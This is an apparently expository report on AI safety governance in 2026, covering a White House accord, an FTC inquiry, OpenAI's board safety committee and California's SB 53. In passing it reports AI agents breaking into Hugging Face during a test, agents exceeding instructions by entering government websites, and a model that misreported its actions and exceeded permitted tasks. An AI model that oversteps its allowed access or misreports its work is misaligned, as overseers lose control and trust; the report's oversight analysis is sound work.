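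| Stated penalty | None | None | None |

The accord is stronger than its predecessors on corporate governance but weaker on public reporting, and it omits the Seoul rule for stopping. The five companies that signed both documents have not thereby withdrawn their Seoul promises, but Anthropic has since made its own pledge to pause depend on what its competitors do.

### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

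The best available evidence comes from a study by Wang and colleagues that appeared at AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics. Their scores rest on 480 judgments, one for each indicator at each company. Two researchers scored every item independently and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. For instance, it is hard to decide whether a company has done enough to "protect children".

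Wang and colleagues scored five of the six signatories of the 2026 accord on their 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%, an average of about 71%. They did not score the sixth, xAI, because it had not signed the 2023 commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments.

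A company earned the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team only if it identified the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, did so. The 2026 signatories used the same verb for their internal checking teams and again left it undefined. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

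A low score does not prove a breach, but the scores can also overstate compliance. A company could raise its score by publishing more about itself. Marking AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A high score also does not show that the pledge changed a company's behaviour, because the company may have planned to do the same things anyway.

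Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it. For the accord, that date would be 29 March 2027, but the signatories have not promised such a report.

### Can a broken promise be a deceptive practice?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the accord has more force than it seems, because companies that break a public promise may face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no law had required them to make those promises.

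Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency must show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead, that consumers who believed it were acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

If a signatory never appointed an outside auditor but kept selling subscriptions, the FTC could point to the words "committed to doing this" and argue that a reasonable customer would expect an auditor to be at work. The agency would also have some support for arguing that the promise was material, because the signatories present the four layers as a way to give customers confidence in the technology.

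The company would reply that "we believe each company should" expresses an opinion. An opinion can be deceptive, for example if the speaker does not hold it, but that is harder to prove than a false statement of fact. "Robust" is the kind of vague praise that courts often treat as sales talk. Because the accord has no deadline, the FTC would also struggle to identify when the company broke its promise. The FTC would have a much easier case if the company later advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had.

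Even a successful case might achieve little at first. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. A signatory could also avoid future claims by announcing that it no longer supports the accord, since customers who know this can hardly rely on the old promise. Deception law does not by itself require a company to have audits, only that it not mislead people about them.

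Cato worries instead that the accord gives the government too much discretion. Nobody has settled whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, whether officials might punish a company by other means, such as export controls, or which agency decides whether controls are robust. A government could use such vague standards against a company it disliked while ignoring the same conduct at another, whereas precise duties would limit officials as well as companies.

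### Where the FTC's inquiry stands

The day after the signing, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating the two companies. On 15 October the agency confirmed that it had sent both companies subpoenas, legally binding demands for evidence, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes each subpoena as more than 50 pages long, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath. The day before the FTC's confirmation, eight states had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

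The inquiry does not test the accord, because the best-known incident behind the inquiry, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, happened in July, more than two months before the signing. The marketing materials demanded in the inquiry may matter more to a deception case, since companies tend to make firmer claims to customers than they made at the White House.

The FTC can also pursue a company for an unfair practice, even if the company made no promise. It would have to show that the company's conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. The agency has used this power against companies that protected customers' data poorly. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they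 instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 30 October, still called the matter an investigation. Ferguson is also a vice chair of a White House task force considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. He has warned companies not to use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, but he and Trump promise strict enforcement of existing law. If the inquiry ends in a settlement, the FTC could demand regular outside assessments, as it did from Facebook in 2012, and the company would risk heavy fines for skipping them.

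## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a board committee that can halt a release

The White House accord asks each company to have an independent board committee that receives audit reports. OpenAI already had a more powerful committee, the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model. OpenAI has promised two state governments that the committee will keep this power. Because the promise is part of a signed agreement, OpenAI cannot withdraw it alone, whereas Anthropic was able to withdraw its pledge to pause.

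### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to ask the states before reorganising, which an ordinary company would not have had to do. California's attorney general protects charitable assets held in the state. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission makes everyone a beneficiary.

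Both officials pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware published parallel conditions the next day.

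OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, before either document, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors who led it. He left that September, when the board set out the committee's powers in a written resolution. The chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

### The terms of the memorandum

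Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In other public benefit corporations, the board decides how much weight to give profit and the public purpose, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability explains in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

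If delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion in sales, directors of another public benefit corporation could treat that loss as a reason not to delay, but OpenAI's directors may not. They can still favour a quick release for mission-related reasons. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers, and a director could sincerely believe that humanity gains from having it sooner. The paragraph excludes profit as a reason but does not specify how cautious directors must be.

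Under paragraph 9, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right must match the committee's practice before the restructuring. OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract and any material amendment, but it has not published the contract or the September 2024 resolution.

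Paragraph 10 lets the committee's chair, who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information that reaches them. This access depends on what managers tell the board, so paragraph 10 does not entitle him to hear about an incident that they consider too minor for the directors.

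Under paragraph 11, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Managers therefore cannot get around the veto by loosening the thresholds. The veto resembles what Calabresi and Melamed called a property rule, since the company needs the committee's consent and cannot pay to override a refusal.

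Paragraph 11 also requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. This requirement is in tension with the promise that the committee "will continue to have" its powers. OpenAI could argue that it may reduce those powers as long as it gives notice. The state could answer that notice applies only to changes that preserve the committee's right to halt a release.

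Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to certain other changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
- a loss of the Foundation's special shares' right to appoint directors, or another material cut in their rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The state may hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense. It has three weeks to negotiate or go to court, but it has no veto under this paragraph.

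Both sides accept the San Francisco Superior Court as the place to settle disputes (paragraph 24). The memorandum has no expiry date, and it can end only if both sides consent in writing (paragraph 27). A future attorney general could agree to end it, and the text doesn't require a public hearing first.

Delaware's conditions would survive such a deal. They repeat the halt right, the chair's access to information and the rule on considering only the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They also require advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. OpenAI would have to persuade two elected officials in different states before it could safely weaken the committee.

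### From test results to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates in its current form from April 2025. Together with the memorandum, it produces a decision in four steps.

1. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while one with "Critical" capability could open routes that have never existed before.
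2. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections.
3. Senior management, which the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision.

The sources differ on how much power the committee has in the fourth step. When OpenAI updated the framework, it wrote that the advisory group's guidance goes to Leadership "for final decisions". In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* itself, the committee only "provides oversight of these decisions". The later memorandum is stronger because it promises the committee a right of approval. Press accounts also treat the committee as having the final say over releases. One is Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця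 зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report that relays TechCrunch.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the early steps in practice. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, but one rated Critical also needs them during development, so OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. It voluntarily informed the White House of the delay, an official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In early September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and began releasing the model to selected customers.

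OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for Critical models to the framework before it had such a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, objects that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having made that update, and so improvised the safeguards. OpenAI had by then announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The committee can refuse a release without a written standard, but its members then have to rely on their own judgment, and outsiders have little to check that judgment against.

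### Training and internal use

Paragraph 11 mentions halting a release but does not mention training or internal use. Paragraph 9 is broader, covering safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". On one reading, the committee can order a pause in training, because training is part of development and pausing it can reduce risk. The company could reply that "up to and including" makes a halted release the most drastic measure available, so halting training would exceed the committee's power. The first reading fits paragraph 9 better. The unpublished contract and resolution may settle the question.

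A right to approve releases is of little use if nobody recognises that a decision needs approval. The committee's veto did not prevent OpenAI's best-known accident, in July 2026, because the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the company was not asking anyone to approve a release. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's technical report, says that on 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not have to stop it. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

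OpenAI has since given its staff clearer instructions to stop internal work. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, the rule covers trial-and-error training and tests with tools. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. These measures can take effect much faster than a board committee could act, but they are the company's own procedures, and the memorandum does not specifically protect them.

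### Who stopped what

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is sworn testimony from Kolter, the person best placed to know. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. But Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders still do not know when or why the committee made the requests. One or both may predate the memorandum, and "requested" leaves open whether the company could have said no.

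OpenAI slowed down several more times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table gives the decision-maker that public accounts identify.

| What stopped or slowed | When | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two model releases | Before mid-May 2026 | The committee asked for the delays, according to Kolter |
| Some frontier training, for two weeks | After the July break-in | OpenAI |
| Larger training runs for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
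| Development of Astra, until safeguards were ready | From 7 August | OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | OpenAI, with reasons from its head of safety systems |

OpenAI used the first training pause to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It restarted the largest run only after setting new safety and security requirements. The September pause followed the discovery that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said in a 30 November essay that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also complained in the essay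 that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, states that OpenAI decided to delay the release after its researchers raised concerns, and does not mention the committee.

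The committee may have taken part in the decision privately, or managers may have dropped the model before it reached the final review. Managers who expect a refusal may not ask for approval, so a veto can influence decisions even when the committee doesn't use it. The shelving is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will forgo a release on safety grounds, but it shows little about whether OpenAI would have released the model without the committee.

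It also concerned release to the public. Jain told CNBC, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. That wording suggests a lower bar for internal use, and the announcement did not say that staff would stop using the model.

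### How independent is the committee?

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people are supposed to supervise the company on behalf of humanity and run it partly on behalf of investors. Only the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but in practice most of those voting on a removal would have their own seats at stake. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the Foundation's control would become meaningless if these directors were loyal mainly to the company. The conflict of interest remains even though OpenAI must train them every year on their separate duties.

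Paragraph 14 of the memorandum required the OpenAI Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on its board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then advised the US government on testing frontier models. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains a government adviser but, in that role, recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

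*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, says the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. It is right about the numbers, since two of the 11 directors cannot outvote the rest. The appointment matters more on the committee, which is smaller. But every member other than Kolter and Christiano must also sit on the company's board, so the two may be a minority on the committee too.

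Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants quick approvals. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

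The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. Without staff, a few part-time outsiders would struggle to examine thousands of test results or notice what a summary leaves out. METR, by comparison, has six employees working inside Anthropic.

OpenAI could fix any shortage of committee staff without changing the memorandum. Paragraph 13 obliges the company to give the Foundation free access to research, models and employees as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. The committee could therefore get full-time analysts if the board insisted, so the board would be partly responsible for a shortage.

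At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit makes grants. Not For Private Gain considers this a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer, but the question was about research, so his answer is weak evidence about oversight. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it said that the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. It did not say how many staff the committee has.

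Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's financial stake in the company could bias the committee towards speed. The Foundation received about 26% of the company's stock, and it will receive more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The extra shares would go to the charity, not to the directors personally, and paragraph 8 forbids directors to consider stockholders' interests in safety decisions. But a director who believes that a richer Foundation could do more good may find it hard to keep the Foundation's finances out of those decisions.

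The stockholders can also remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to pass it, assuming one vote per share. Stockholders cannot remove Kolter or Christiano this way because neither sits on the company's board.

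Most of these criticisms are hard to test because outsiders do not know what the approval right covers, which incidents the committee heard about, or how it voted. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The company had published none by September 2026 and does not appear to have published one since, although a year has passed since the restructuring. Even a report published on time might not answer these questions, because the memorandum does not require it to cover the committee's work.

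OpenAI's safety framework has drawn a similar complaint. In May 2026 the company published a second, narrower document for legal compliance, which Not For Private Gain took as a sign of weaker commitment to the rest of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) had already stated in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires.

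### The attorneys general

If the company released a model against the committee's decision, the Foundation would be the natural plaintiff under the contract. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also direct the company, so they would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to sue. The attorneys general matter because they do not share that conflict.

California could sue in San Francisco and ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises in the memorandum. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so the state would need such an order to enforce it, and a court can back the order with penalties for contempt. The state could also use its general power over charities, since it "reserves all rights and waives none". The public has no obvious right to sue under the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the two parties.

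Both attorneys general can also act when the committee fails. The Foundation's directors owe duties of loyalty and care to its mission and its beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain argues that the states could step in if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This would be hard to prove, because directors who approved a release for profit would rarely write down that motive, and courts usually defer to informed directors with no personal stake.

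The states get some information about OpenAI through regular meetings. Senior managers must meet California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not require the Safety and Security Committee to attend or to send its decisions to the state. California is also investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and that investigation gives the office another way to obtain documents.

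The attorneys general had the most leverage before October 2025, while they could still oppose the restructuring. Two months later, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI, as Mint reports. A court would be reluctant to unwind a company after investors had put in that much money. It seems much more likely to order OpenAI to honour a particular halt or give the committee more staff.

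### Stockholders and the duty to oversee

Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue directors who fail to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's holding at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If that was still 26% of OpenAI, the company was worth about $770 billion and a 2% stake about $15 billion. For a company listed on a national exchange, a stake worth $2 million is also enough, so far more investors could sue if OpenAI went public.

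Even then, stockholder lawsuits are a poor way to challenge safety decisions. Paragraph 8 requires directors to consider only the mission on safety, so they have no competing interests to balance. A stockholder would probably have to argue that the directors broke the charter, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply the 2% rule to that claim. Investors also have little reason to challenge an early release that makes money. They are more likely to sue after an accident lowers the value of their shares.

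After an accident, stockholders could bring a Caremark claim, which accuses directors of failing to oversee the company. The name comes from a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. Under the test that Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted, directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, so carelessness alone is not enough.

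Most such claims fail, but two have gone forward where safety was central to the business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. In 2021 a lower Delaware court let stockholders sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of aircraft safety before two crashes of the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

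The committee would help OpenAI's directors rebut a claim that they had no oversight system. It could hurt them on the second part of the test, because it gives warnings a way to reach them. If minutes showed that directors learned of agents escaping their test environments and did nothing, a plaintiff would have the beginnings of a case. If managers never told them, the directors could say they had no warning to ignore, unless the reporting system was so poor that it hardly counted as one.

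Courts have also applied the doctrine mainly to breaches of law, and have been reluctant to apply it to business risks that turned out badly. A dangerous but legal release might therefore fall outside it. The Foundation has no stockholders, so a similar claim against its directors would normally have to come from an attorney general. The company's stockholders would sue on its behalf, so any damages they won would go to the company, and people injured by the model would have to bring their own claims.

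## California's SB 53: a company's own safety framework made a legal duty

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The year before, he had vetoed SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

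SB 53 lets companies write their own safety rules and then holds them to those rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains the reasoning. Legislators risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design the precautions, and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

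### How a policy becomes a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the bill omitted "implement" and "comply with", a company could publish a framework and then ignore it.

A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. The count includes later fine-tuning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,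 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

In the framework, the company must describe how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests its models against them
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
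- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight
- draws on national and international standards, keeps the framework up to date, and makes sure that staff carry it out

The company must review the framework at least once a year, but it can amend it at any time without anyone's consent. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, much as Anthropic did, as long as it gave reasons. It might even loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule four weeks later. The state could argue that a new rule is not part of the framework until it is published, but the statute does not settle the point.

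When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may put this in a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

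### What the state hears

A company must publish a summary only when it makes a model available to outsiders. For models it uses internally, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The statute gives the office no power to demand the tests behind the summary or to make the company change its conduct.

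A developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts.

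OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would be hard to classify under this definition. It caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking ability, not deception, but OpenAI could argue that breaking through a security barrier isn't a deceptive technique. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

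The public will learn less than the state, because incident reports and companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but only with anonymised and combined information.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the state about breaches that a company's own reports leave out. The full statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial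 danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The new protection does not cover reports to journalists. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

The whistleblower protections are the only part of SB 53 that gives individuals a right to sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The rules of proof favour the employee. If a company dismisses a safety tester two weeks after she reports a breach to the attorney general, and she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can grant her temporary protection while the case continues,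 and an appeal does not suspend that protection. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her legal fees.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company need not share it with that director. The quarterly reports could matter in a Caremark claim, since directors who received them would find it hard to argue that nobody had warned them.

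### What the law does not do

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for how good that approach must be. A company could arguably meet the requirement to describe its use of outside testers by writing, "We will use outside testers when we consider it useful." Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, describes the law's floor as low because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

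The statute gives no state body a right to halt training, internal use or release. If a company promised in its framework to stop at a certain threshold but went ahead anyway, SB 53 would provide only for a fine, which is a pay rule in Calabresi and Melamed's terms. The attorney general might get a court order under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, the attorney general's office alleged a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

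Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. People injured by a model cannot sue under SB 53, even if the company broke its framework, but the law does not affect their rights under other laws. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic information about its models and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

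### The price of a violation

The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can be at most $1 million. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

The statute does not define how to count violations, so the total depends on how a court counts them. For example, Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report a second Midas Project allegation against OpenAI, that it released three models between June and September without publishing risk ratings in any of its framework's four categories. The framework defines ratings for only three of the categories, not harmful manipulation. If the state proved the claim for those three categories, a court could count the violations in several ways.

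| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needs to take in that sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing failure | 1 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Each release | 3 | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| Each missing rating | 9 | $9 million | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| Each day, if the failure lasted 100 days | 100 | $100 million | 22 hours |

Counting violations by release seems most natural, since the company must publish a report for each new model. Daily counting is the least likely, because legislators who want daily fines usually write them into the law. A court could still treat a longer breach as more severe. A single event can also break several duties. A company that ignored a rule in its framework, left this out of its report on the model and then claimed to have complied might face three violations.

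None of these totals comes close to the $1 billion needed to deter the early release in the worked example at the start. To reach that amount, a court would have to find 1,000 violations and impose the maximum fine for each. A finding that a company had broken a safety law could also put off customers and help other plaintiffs.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three kinds of hacking test: professional puzzle competitions, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High,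 but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers several safeguards. One of them, listed in a table, is protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The table's safeguard column sets no further condition, but the adjacent column describes the risk as depending on a second capability. There, a model that can bypass OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage all other risks. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

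The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by rating the model High for cyber capability without implementing the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, a reading it had explained in the system card. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had found no long-range autonomy in the model. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

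Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not show that the new one lacked the ability. OpenAI had also assumed that the new model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it did not make the same assumption about autonomy.

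The wording supports the Midas Project's reading, because the condition appears only in the description of the risk. OpenAI's reading partly fits the rule's purpose, since a model that cannot act for long on its own is less able to escape control. But the framework already covers that argument by listing "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. Low autonomy would then be one way to satisfy the rule, and OpenAI would still have had to set out the evidence in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI says the model completed its full testing and governance process, so it may have done much of this work anyway.

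The allegation also has a weak point, because the disputed rule covers large-scale internal deployment and a public release alone would not break it. The state would have to prove that OpenAI also used the model widely inside the company. Such use seems likely for a leading coding model, but outsiders cannot easily check.

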